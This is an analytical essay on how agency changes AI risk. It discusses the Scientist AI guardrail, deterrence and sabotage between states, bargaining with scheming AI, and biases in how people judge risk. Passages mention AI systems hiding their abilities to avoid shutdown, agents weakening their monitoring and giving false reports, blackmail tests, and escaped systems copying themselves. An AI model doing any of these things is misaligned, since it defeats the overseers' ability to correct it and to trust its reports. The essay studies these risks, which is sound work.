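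Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, wants to remove goals from the model itself, not just from the software around it. Bengio and colleagues identify three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goal-directedness. They think an AI system needs all three to pose a serious risk of loss of control. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and very few ways to affect the world.

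The system combines a world model, which proposes causal explanations of the data, with an inference machine, which uses those explanations to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It keeps several explanations instead of committing to the best one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives a 70% probability to the epidemic spreading through well water and 30% to it spreading through the air. The minister asks whether closing the wells would end the epidemic within a month. If water is the cause, the chance is 90%, and if air is the cause, it is 5%. The answer is

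0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 64.5%.

A system that assumed the more likely cause would have given an answer of 90%. The Scientist AI could also suggest an experiment for humans to carry out that would distinguish between the two explanations, such as comparing people who boiled their water with people who didn't.

The minister therefore gets probabilities for plans, but the plans themselves have to come from elsewhere, such as her staff or a separate program. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, describes the design as a generator of ideas checked by a neutral estimator. The ministry would then act on the plan it preferred.

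Bengio and colleagues concede that asking the system for plans may bring back some of the old dangers, since searching for plans that are likely to succeed resembles pursuing a goal. A user could also build an agent around it by repeatedly asking what to do next, doing it and reporting the result. And the Scientist AI might answer a question about making a virus more contagious as accurately as one about stopping it, and Nielsen's cultist would need only the first answer. Bengio and colleagues want a second copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, backed by security measures and laws.

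### Answering without trying to influence the result

Bengio thinks that learning to imitate human writing can give a language model human drives, such as self-preservation, and that training on people's ratings can teach it to please them instead of informing them. The Scientist AI would avoid imitation by labelling its data differently. If an official wrote in March that an outbreak was under control, the data would record only that the official wrote this, and when. The system would then estimate the probability that the outbreak really was under control, using evidence such as hospital admissions. It might also consider other explanations for the statement, such as that the official wanted to win an election.

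The system would also be trained without regard to the effects of its answers. This matters because forecasts can be self-fulfilling, as when an attacker used the experts' ranking to choose his attack. Suppose that publishing a high probability of a medicine shortage leads people to hoard the medicine, and a shortage follows 95% of the time. If the system publishes a low probability, people stay calm and a shortage follows 20% of the time. Forecasts of 95% and 20% would then both be correct, because each would match the chance of a shortage once it was published.

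If the developers rewarded the system for its accuracy after publication, it would score better by forecasting the shortage. A 95% forecast that comes true 95% of the time has an average squared error of 0.0475, compared with 0.16 for a 20% forecast that comes true 20% of the time. The system would therefore learn to cause shortages, even though it did not want them and every forecast was honest.

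In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking an AI what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. That removes the incentive to influence events through the forecast, but the answer may be wrong once people read it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats publication as an event whose effects the system can predict but never learns to prefer. The paper calls this consequence-invariant training. If either of two forecasts would prove correct once published, separate software chooses between them using rules that people can inspect, and it can pick the one that does less harm.

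Under this condition, developers can't reward the system for its effects on the world or choose between versions by how well they perform after release. They can add later events to the training data for a future version, but only as facts to explain. A company that kept whichever version its customers preferred would violate the condition, so the commercial pressure that turns tools into agents could also undermine the training.

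The design also includes a guardrail, which compares the chance of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the chance of harm too much, the system withholds it. The authors acknowledge that this assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and in an epidemic it may not be. Suppose a plan would save 100,000 lives but raise the chance of a new pandemic that kills 10 million people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The added risk would cause 9,000 deaths on average, so the plan is well worth it on these figures. A guardrail that blocked any tenfold rise in the chance of a new pandemic would still withhold it.

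### How strong is the safety argument?

The main result of the 2026 paper concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the specified harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. The authors group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. They let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

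chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of training producing a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, that limit would be 100%, which would rule nothing out.

The paper predicts that *R* will be tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together. Suppose a disaster needed 20 particular underestimates of risk, each with a one-in-ten chance. If they were independent, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. The paper also predicts that *C* will be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for causing harm.

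The weak point is the assumption of independence, as it was with the three safeguards. One misunderstanding about a family of viruses could produce all 20 underestimates at once, and the chance might then be closer to one in ten than one in 10²⁰. The argument excludes honest mistakes, so it wouldn't cover a misunderstanding that came from poor data. If the misunderstanding came from the way the network learned, *R* or *C* would have to be larger. The paper doesn't include measurements of either, so the proof mainly shows what researchers would have to establish.

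The paper also leaves out deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Someone still has to define the harm, which the authors call very difficult. They say that a definition able to withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They think the guardrail can work with an imperfect definition because they don't train the predictor to get around it.

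### What exists at the end of 2026

There is good evidence for Karnofsky's proposal when the AI is not very powerful. Route planners and chatbots are very useful without acting, but nobody has tested whether people can check the plans of a system far more intelligent than they are. Parts of Drexler's proposal also exist as specialised AI services. His larger idea, that such services could make a powerful general agent unnecessary, has not been tested.

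The Scientist AI is still mostly a proposal. The 2026 paper lists requirements for preparing the training data but gives no finished method, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments that would test that paper's assumptions. LawZero has also published a non-technical overview of the design and an experiment on existing language models, which could often identify the sentence whose internal processing researchers had altered. That result bears on whether a model might detect that it is in training, but the experiment did not test the Scientist AI itself. In July 2026 LawZero announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help it train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

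LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's favourable article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). They would first act as a guardrail for other companies' AI, estimating the harm an agent's next action might do and blocking it if the risk was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends this use as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

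Using a guardrail is sensible because companies are already building agents, but the assessor must again account for a hazard that adapts. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. If its errors were independent, an agent that kept proposing different harmful actions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved in 1,000 attempts. If the operators shut the agent down after three refusals, its chance would be about 0.3%. Bengio and colleagues also say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with the companies building those agents.

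## Can a hazard that reasons be deterred or bargained with?

An AI system without goals might be safer, but people couldn't threaten it or bargain with it. They can't do either with an asteroid, so they can only deflect it or get out of its way. A bank robber can work out how to open a safe, but fear of prison may keep him from trying.

Brown and Cox, who showed how an intelligent attacker can defeat a conventional risk calculation, also wrote that deterrence "plays no role" in probabilistic risk assessment for safety systems but is important in security. They recommended spending part of a defence budget on making attacks look less worthwhile, for example by revealing some countermeasures. This partly conflicts with the case for secrecy, because a defence that attackers don't know about can't deter them, though it may still stop an attack.

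### What deterrence requires

Deterrence works when an opponent's expected gain from acting is smaller than the expected loss from the response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile government is considering an attack that would be worth 100 to it and has a 50% chance of success. Its expected gain is 50. The victim threatens a response that would cost the attacker 200. The attacker sees an 80% chance that the victim could work out who was responsible, an 80% chance that it would then dare to respond, and an 80% chance that the response would reach its target. The expected loss is

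0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 200 ≈ 102,

so the attacker holds back. If each 80% fell to 60%, the expected loss would be only about 43, and the government would attack even though the threatened punishment was as severe as before.

Deterrence therefore needs an opponent that

1. values something it could lose;
2. believes the threat;
3. expects the defender to identify it;
4. expects the response to reach it.

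The punishment must also depend on what the opponent does. Someone who expects the same punishment either way has no reason to hold back.

States with nuclear weapons meet these conditions fairly well. They have cities to lose and leaders who want to stay in power, they can't move their territory, and satellites can usually see where a missile came from. Governments have also protected each other's ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. A terrorist group with a stolen warhead would be much harder to deter, because it might have no territory and its members might welcome death.

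Deterrence also creates a danger that asteroids don't pose, because a government ready to retaliate may do so by mistake. This is why it mattered that Petrov doubted the missile warning on his screen. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is some evidence that deterrence works, but luck could explain part of it.

### Can anyone deter an AI system?

An AI system might not value its own survival. A threat to shut it down would still matter if shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal, but much less if another copy would carry on. A system that cared only about finishing its current task might be indifferent to what happened afterwards.

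The threat may also be hard to believe. Like Harari, Hendrycks and colleagues expect dependence to make AI harder to switch off, and a capable system would know this. They also think that AI could make cyberattacks harder to trace and that an escaped system might copy itself to scattered datacentres. Investigators might not know whether a person or a machine was responsible or, if it was a machine, which copy.

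In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggest a partial answer to the problem of copies. They argue that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. If so, a defender could threaten the goal the copies share without finding the guilty one. Among other things, they suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips, which might hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people. They also point out that an off switch can deter even if it might fail. In the invented example above, a 50% chance of losing 200 would be enough.

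But they think threats alone would fail, because the punishment wouldn't depend on what the AI did. Companies own their AI systems and may delete or retrain them at will. A system whose goals differ from its owner's can expect this as soon as the owner finds out, whether or not it has harmed anyone, so a threat to delete it for bad behaviour gives it no further reason to behave well.

### Sabotage as a threat between states

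Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. If a state tried to build AI that could escape control or let the state dominate its rivals, those rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with spying and covert interference in training, and might then attack the project's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its datacentres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this situation.

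MAIM threatens a government deciding whether to build an AI system, not the system itself, which rivals would sabotage. This makes the conditions for deterrence easier to meet, since governments have plenty to lose and large datacentres are hard to hide or protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long as usual. But if an AI system had already escaped, the threat to sabotage the project that created it would give it no reason to behave. MAIM could reduce the risk of such an escape only by discouraging governments from building the system.

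Covert sabotage may not work as a deterrent under this plan. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise many cyberattacks. A government that mistook sabotage for ordinary bugs would lose time, but it wouldn't learn that its rivals were willing to carry out their threat. The plan also depends on governments being rational. To guard against terrorists and other rogue actors, it relies on denying them advanced chips and dangerous models.

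### The case for trading with AI

Salib and Goldstein think offers could work when threats don't. They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with human ones. In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
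|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, it yields 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

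A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 units of value to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, 1,667 trades are worth more to either side than an attack. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines.

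The arithmetic depends on both sides valuing distant trades almost as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein leave the discounting of later trades out of their model and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth no more than 3,000. Trading would be worth more than attacking only if the value fell by less than 0.06% each time, or if the trades were bigger.

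Even when both sides would gain more from trading than from attacking, each has to trust the other. A side that tries to trade with an attacker gets nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only when the other side is more than 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to one in six. Salib and Goldstein accept that both sides might still attack, and hope that granting AIs rights early would show that people meant to cooperate.

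They support their case with evidence about people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence may not apply to AI, because these groups needed each other's goods and could not copy themselves or double their abilities in a year.

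### Promises that nobody can check

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* explains that a deal is possible only if the other party behaves better because of the offer and responds to whether people keep their side of it. Rocks and calculators do neither, so nobody makes deals with them. An AI system could meet this standard without having consistent goals in every situation.

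The deals people can make with an AI depend on what they can verify. If a system offers evidence that it has been sabotaging safety research, researchers may be able to confirm it at once. But they can usually test a promise never to try to take over only by waiting, and by the time the system breaks it, it may be too late to respond. A company's promises to an AI may be no more reliable, since the company can't commit its government, let alone future generations, to keep them.

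A record of honest trading justifies only limited trust in an AI system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust and then breaks its word when the stakes are highest. A thousand fair trades in computing time would be weak evidence of how the same system would act if it could seize the datacentre.

Better ways of making binding promises would help, but they would also make threats more believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems could use the ability to commit themselves for extortion and brinkmanship. A criminal could also threaten an AI system, for example by telling a company's AI agent that she will delete the company's customer records unless it pays her. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) discusses giving the agent an extra goal,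 which here might be to protect a worthless file as if it mattered as much as the records. If the agent is also slightly less willing to pay when she threatens the records, she will do better to threaten the file, and deleting it would harm nobody. This works only if she believes the agent cares about the file.

### When one side keeps getting stronger

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes the most direct objection to relying on trade. If an AI doesn't care about people, their leverage comes from what it would lose without their help and the damage they could do if negotiations failed. In Mohseni's model, people can stay as well off as they were before AI only if these two together exceed the share of resources needed to keep them that well off.

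Suppose people need 30% of all resources. The AI would lose 20% of its output without their help, and they could destroy another 15%. Their leverage is 35%, so the condition holds. If the AI's output then doubles while the amount people can destroy stays the same, that amount is only 7.5% of the new output. Their leverage falls to 27.5%, and the condition fails, even though the AI would still lose 20% of its output without their help.

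Salib and Goldstein reply that trade could survive a large gap in ability. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might leave them the less valuable work so that it could concentrate on the rest, an idea economists call comparative advantage. Mohseni answers that human work would have to be worth more than what people need to live on. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell sharply. Mohseni assumes without proof that human leverage shrinks as AI improves. If AI made people much more productive, they might need only a small share of resources to stay as well off, and it would be easier for their work to be worth more than they need.

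A growing gap in power can also be dangerous before it is large, because the side getting stronger can't convincingly promise to keep today's terms, and the weaker side may want to act while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union for this reason. People might likewise shut down a useful AI system because of what it could become. Mohseni shows that a rule of halting any system that becomes too capable could give even a well-meaning one a reason to hide its abilities, which would make safety tests less informative.

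Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI with rights might use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed to trade. Giving it rights would then have delayed a conflict and made it worse. They propose that an AI with rights also have duties, such as not improving itself without human oversight.

A more modest proposal is to bargain only with systems that are still weak. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have little chance of taking over. Such a system might accept payment for revealing that it is working against them, because it has few better options. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the proposal, says in a summary (*Linkpost*, 2025) that systems powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't want such a deal.

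### Machines that can refuse

An AI system's judgement can also protect people without threats or payments. A coded lock on a warhead keeps out anyone without the code, but it opens for a murderous order as well as a lawful one if the code is correct. A soldier who recognises that an order is murderous may refuse to fire. An AI system may also refuse a murderous request, such as one from Nielsen's cultist.

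Refusals by current models are useful but not dependable. Salib and Goldstein cite a *Guardian* report from August 2025 that ChatGPT had offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too good at exploiting security flaws to release to the public. It would have had less reason to do so if it could have relied on the model to refuse hackers. How often models refuse depends on the request, its wording and whether somebody has retrained the model to comply. Hendrycks and colleagues treat refusal training as only one part of preventing misuse, alongside measures such as checking who the customers are.

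Refusal is less reliable among copies of one AI model than among people. Suppose a coup needs ten officials, and each has a 30% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten go along is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the plotters replace them with ten copies of a model that also has a 30% chance of refusing, and the copies all respond alike, the chance is 70%. The model would need to refuse about 97% of the time to match the ten officials.

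A system that can judge and refuse an order to kill might also refuse an order to shut down. Developers have to train it to resist some instructions and accept others, even when people lie about which kind they are giving.

### When agency raises a risk and when it lowers one

Whether agency makes a hazard more dangerous depends on how much it changes the number of attempts and their chance of success. Suppose a hazard without agency gets past a safeguard 10% of the time, and one that can look for weaknesses gets past it 90% of the time. Deterrence, bargaining or refusal would have to prevent eight out of nine attempts to cancel the difference. If looking for weaknesses raised the chance only to 20%, preventing half the attempts would be enough.

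States with nuclear weapons may well pass this test. They could defeat most defences, but they have much to lose and rivals know where to find them. An escaped AI system that had copied itself widely and no longer needed people would probably fail it. A system that its developers can still switch off is more hopeful, provided it gains more by cooperating than by waiting. That could change with each new model, so evidence that one version keeps its bargains or refuses harmful orders may not hold for a more capable successor.

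## Does talk of agency distort people's judgement of risk?

Agency can make a hazard more dangerous, and people can still overestimate the added danger. The calculations about patient attackers and shared faults concern the hazard itself, so they don't show whether people overreact to agency, which is a psychological question. A critic might suspect that Harari's contrast between bombs and AI persuades people mainly because they find machines that make choices frightening.

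### The same harm with and without a culprit

*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013) gives the clearest evidence that intent can distort even factual judgements. In one experiment, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose to make the employees work harder. The loss was the same in both versions, but people who thought he had meant it rated the harm 39% higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

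In another experiment, 55 people read about a water shortage, watched a list of costs flash past and estimated the total, which was $2,862. The average estimate was $2,753 when no one had caused the shortage on purpose, and $5,120, or 79% too high, when a man had deliberately diverted the river. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that the error persisted when the researchers paid people to be accurate, and when they gave them a separate space for punitive damages.

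Accounts differ on what the comparison group read. The Association for Psychological Science describes a drought, while Scientific American describes an accidental diversion. If it was a drought, the two stories differed both in whether a person caused the shortage and in whether he intended it. The experiment with the chief executive avoids this problem because he caused the loss in both versions.

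In four experiments reported in *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards*, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) found that participants judged the same outcome, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. Participants also rated nuclear power worse than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute this to the feelings that each hazard arouses.

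There seems to be no exact replication, but an earlier study found a similar pattern. In *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011) asked 185 people, mostly students, about ten pairs of equally severe harms. For electrical burns, 86 preferred lightning as the cause, 28 preferred a power line, and 71 had no preference. Yet 127 of the 185 found lightning scarier, so people did not simply prefer the cause that frightened them less.

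A power line has no more agency than lightning does. Rudski and colleagues asked a second group of 91 people about responsibility and outrage. The preference for natural harms seemed to remain after the researchers allowed for both, although ten pairs are too few to be sure. Some of the preference may therefore come from a belief that nature is kind, which *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* finds even among people who have lived through natural disasters. That belief can't explain why anyone would fear AI more than a warhead, because both are artificial.

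The effect also depends on what researchers ask. In a Dutch field study, Bulte, de Zeeuw and colleagues found that people would pay significantly more to correct environmental problems caused by humans than those caused by nature (*The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems*). But when the same team asked how much compensation people would demand, the cause made no significant difference (de Zeeuw, Bulte and colleagues, 2004, *Do causes of environmental problems affect hicksian equivalent surplus?*). Paying more to correct human damage need not be a mistake, since it might discourage future polluters.

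None of these experiments compared a weapon that people use with a machine that acts on its own. A nuclear attack would be highly intentional, so the bias that Ames and Fiske found should inflate estimates of nuclear war too. It might even inflate them more than estimates of AI risk, because a human enemy would carry out the attack.

### Dread, and threats without a face

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied which properties of a hazard make people afraid of it, and reviewed this work in *Perception of risk* (1987). In such studies, people rate many hazards on many scales, and researchers look for scales whose ratings rise and fall together. For example, McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic had 68 students rate 65 threats to the natural environment on 30 characteristics.

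Slovic found two main groups of characteristics. Sacramento State's *Honors 101* describes the first as dread, which is high for hazards that are uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and dangerous to future generations. It describes the second as unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power is a typical dreaded hazard, and genetically engineered food is a typical unfamiliar one.

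People can dread a technology that has no agency, as they do nuclear power. An AI system that resisted correction would presumably score high on both groups of characteristics. A high score wouldn't prove that people were overreacting, because a hazard that nobody can control is more dangerous than one that can be switched off. Risk assessments should therefore include some of the causes of dread, such as lack of control, even though dread itself is a poor measure of risk.

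The psychologist Daniel Gilbert used the same kind of bias to explain neglect. In an essay for the *Los Angeles Times*, reprinted on his blog in Random House's *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), he asked why Americans worried more about terrorism than about climate change. He argued that human brains evolved to respond to threats with four features:

1. a human being intends the harm;
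2. the threat offends people's moral feelings;
3. it is immediate;
4. it arrives suddenly.

Terrorism has all four features, while climate change has none. Gilbert wrote, "Global warming isn't trying to kill us, and that's a shame." He added that people worried more about anthrax, which killed almost no one in a typical year, than about influenza, which killed 250,000 to 500,000.

Gilbert's essay is an argument rather than an experiment, and the threats it compares differ in four ways at once, so it can't show how much the lack of an enemy matters. Comparing death tolls can also mislead when one threat adapts. Anthrax attacks may be rare partly because governments guard against them, and a terrorist might notice if governments stopped. That justifies some spending on a threat that has killed few people, but it doesn't show that governments spent the right amount.

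If Gilbert is right, stories about machines with evil intentions could draw attention away from AI dangers that nobody intends, such as the competitive pressure that led Uber's engineers to turn off an emergency brake. His argument also suggests that people could neglect a machine that adapts and does serious harm if it never seems malicious and its effects build up slowly.

### Does human-like language change minds?

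In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (June 2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues tested whether the way people write about AI affects what readers think of it. They analysed answers from 815 US residents with no background in computer science. Each person answered questions, read seven or eight pages of articles, passed a comprehension test and then answered more questions.

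The researchers used four sets of articles that explained either language models or recommendation systems in a neutral tone, with two versions for each subject. One version used verbs associated with people and presented the AI as acting by itself, while the other used more mechanical verbs and presented it as something people use. For instance, what nobody fully understands is "how they think and make the decisions they do" in the first version and the mechanisms behind the models in the second.

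A fifth group of 97 people read about the dangers of AI. The articles included an account of Anthropic's blackmail tests and a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

The table shows results averaged across the two technologies. People answered on five-point scales, except on responsibility, where they ranked the user, the developer and the AI system from 1 (most responsible) to 3.

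| Question | Change after human-like wording | Change after mechanical wording | Change after articles on dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could humans lose control of AI? | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| How responsible is the AI system for harm? (rank) | +0.01 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| How much can safety testing achieve? | +0.17 | +0.20 | −0.32 |
| Is AI good for society? | +0.12 | +0.09 | −0.40 |

The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For loss of control, the results were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the size they considered plausible. The evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors from about 4 to 9, and was inconclusive for the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

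The articles about dangers did make readers less confident in safety testing and more negative about AI's effect on society. Whether this was an overreaction depends on whether their earlier confidence was justified.

People in every group agreed less the second time that humans might lose control, probably because the researchers asked different and more extreme questions. The drop was much smaller among people who had read about dangers. Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers and found the change inconclusive, but judging by the other groups, the articles seem to have made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been.

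People also wrote descriptions of a chatbot before and after reading. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that the articles on dangers led people to describe it in more human-like terms, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, which is inconclusive on their own scale.

The study is good evidence against a large, immediate effect of wording. A small effect could still matter across millions of readers or build up over years. Also, 89% of the participants had already used a chatbot, so they may have had firm impressions before they started. More importantly for risk assessment, the study did not test whether describing the same dangerous incident in different words changes people's estimates of how likely it is to happen again.

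### Who gets the blame?

Critics also charge that calling a machine an agent shifts blame away from the people who build and deploy it, a concern that Margaryan raised in reply to Harari. The sentence "An AI agent breached a Medicare portal" leaves out who gave the agent its task, connected it to the internet or decided how closely to watch it. Leaving these people out might help a company avoid blame. In 2024 Air Canada denied liability for wrong information that its website's chatbot gave a customer, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

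Hou and colleagues tested one part of this criticism, that human-like wording shifts blame onto machines. Readers ranked the AI system's responsibility almost the same under both wordings, with a difference of about a hundredth of a place, and the developers' rank barely changed either. But most of the scenarios involved mistaken information, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, and people might answer differently about an agent that had broken into something. A survey also can't show what a company's lawyers will argue.

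Even if talk of agency tempts people to excuse an AI system's makers, they don't have to. Employers are generally liable for harm their staff do in the course of their work, although the staff make their own decisions. In many places, someone who keeps an animal they know is dangerous is liable if it injures somebody, however carefully they guarded it. The owner has this duty because the animal can act on its own. By the same reasoning, a company that knows its AI system looks for ways around obstacles has less excuse for being surprised when the system finds one.

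Neither comparison fits perfectly. A dog usually has one owner, whereas one company may have trained an AI model, another may have connected it to tools and a customer may have given it the task. An employee can pay damages or go to prison, but at present an AI system can do neither, so if people blame only the machine, nobody compensates the victim.

Calling AI a tool can also shift blame, because people tend to hold the user of a tool responsible for what it does. Before they read anything, participants in Hou and colleagues' study on average ranked the user as most responsible, then the developer, then the AI system. A developer that wanted to avoid liability might do better to call its product a tool and accuse the customer of misusing it.

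### The opposite mistake

Someone who thinks talk of agents belongs in science fiction may treat an adaptive system as passive. OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring that was supposed to constrain them. An engineer who regarded this as an ordinary fault might repair the monitoring, record an equipment failure and leave the agents with the same access. If the agents respond to obstacles by trying something else, the repaired monitoring could fail again for a reason the engineer didn't record. A hasty reader of Archer and Suhendra's argument that such systems are not going rogue could make this mistake.

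An invented example shows how the two mistakes compare. A company can pay 10 for a second safeguard that would prevent a loss of 100. Without it, the chance of the loss is 30% if the system adapts and 2% if it doesn't. If the company wrongly assumes that the system adapts, it spends 10 to avoid an expected loss of 2, which leaves it 8 worse off. If it wrongly assumes that the system is passive, it saves 10 but takes on an expected loss of 30, which leaves it 20 worse off. It should buy the safeguard if it thinks the chance that the system adapts is above about 29%.

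With other numbers, overreacting would be the worse mistake. In this case, the word "agent" would change the company's decision if it raised an assessor's estimate of that chance from 20% to 40%, but not if it raised the estimate from 50% to 70%, because the company would buy the safeguard at either figure.

### Checking an estimate for bias

A bias in the audience can explain why an argument is popular, but it doesn't show that the argument's premises are false. People may be quick to fear snakes, for instance, but some snakes are venomous. In the earlier example of three safeguards, a hazard that could wait got through over 300 times as often as a yearly fire, and that result doesn't depend on whether people find waiting machines sinister.

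Bias matters more when people have to guess the numbers. Many estimates of AI risk, including Carlsmith's, rest on personal judgement, and fear of a scheming machine could raise them. Ames and Fiske's participants overestimated damage by 79%. An error of that size could reverse a comparison between two risks that differ by half, but not one between risks that differ three-hundredfold.

An assessor can guard against this error by having someone add up the losses without knowing what caused them. For likelihood, the assessor can describe the system's behaviour without mental terms. For example, a report might replace "The agent wanted to escape its restrictions" with "In 40 trials with access to the file blocked, the program requested the file by another route in 12" (the figures are invented). Two groups of reviewers could then estimate the chance of a breach, one from this description and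 the other from a version with words such as "wanted" and "tried". If the estimates differed, the wording would have affected them.

The plainer version leaves out mental terms but must still include the 12 trials, because they are evidence of adaptation. Hou and colleagues often changed sentences about an AI doing something into sentences about people using the AI. That works for an article about chatbots, but here "someone used an agent to breach the portal" would suggest that a person intended the breach, which may be false.

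Suppose reviewers who read that an agent "lied" about weakening its monitoring expect more concealment than those who read that it "gave a false report". Their higher estimate may be more accurate. An assessor can test this by checking whether the agent gives false reports more often when a true one would lead to tighter restrictions. If it does, the reviewers who read "lied" predicted better, whether or not the agent intended to deceive anyone.

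## How do risk assessors deal with agency in practice?

An agent that gives false reports whenever a true one would bring tighter restrictions has a dangerous propensity, even if its capabilities are ordinary. Regulators and AI companies now include propensities in their formal assessments, but they are much better at measuring capabilities.

### What the rules ask for

EU law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those that could harm society on a large scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. Developers don't have to sign the code and can show that they comply with the law in other ways, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), which gave 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement would begin.

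A developer that signs must identify the risks from a model, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and start again. It must also review its whole safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. One such reason is that a model has "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities".

Because of the words "and/or", if a company retrains a model to give up less easily, the change could be grounds for a review under the code even if the model gets no better at hacking. A rule based only on capabilities would not cover the change.

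CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers must always assess under the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers must also consider a model's propensities and its affordances, which include the tools and access that people give it. The code formally covers models, not the products built from them. But developers should still take account of the software that others may connect to a model, which matters because that software can turn a chatbot into an agent.

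Propensity is broader than agency. CSET's example is a tendency to make things up, which a model can have without choosing actions for their results. The code therefore fits the weak thesis better than the strong one.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review that Bengio chaired, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. The fit is slightly awkward, because a system would have to work well to evade its operators. According to the report, current systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not enough of them to bring it about.

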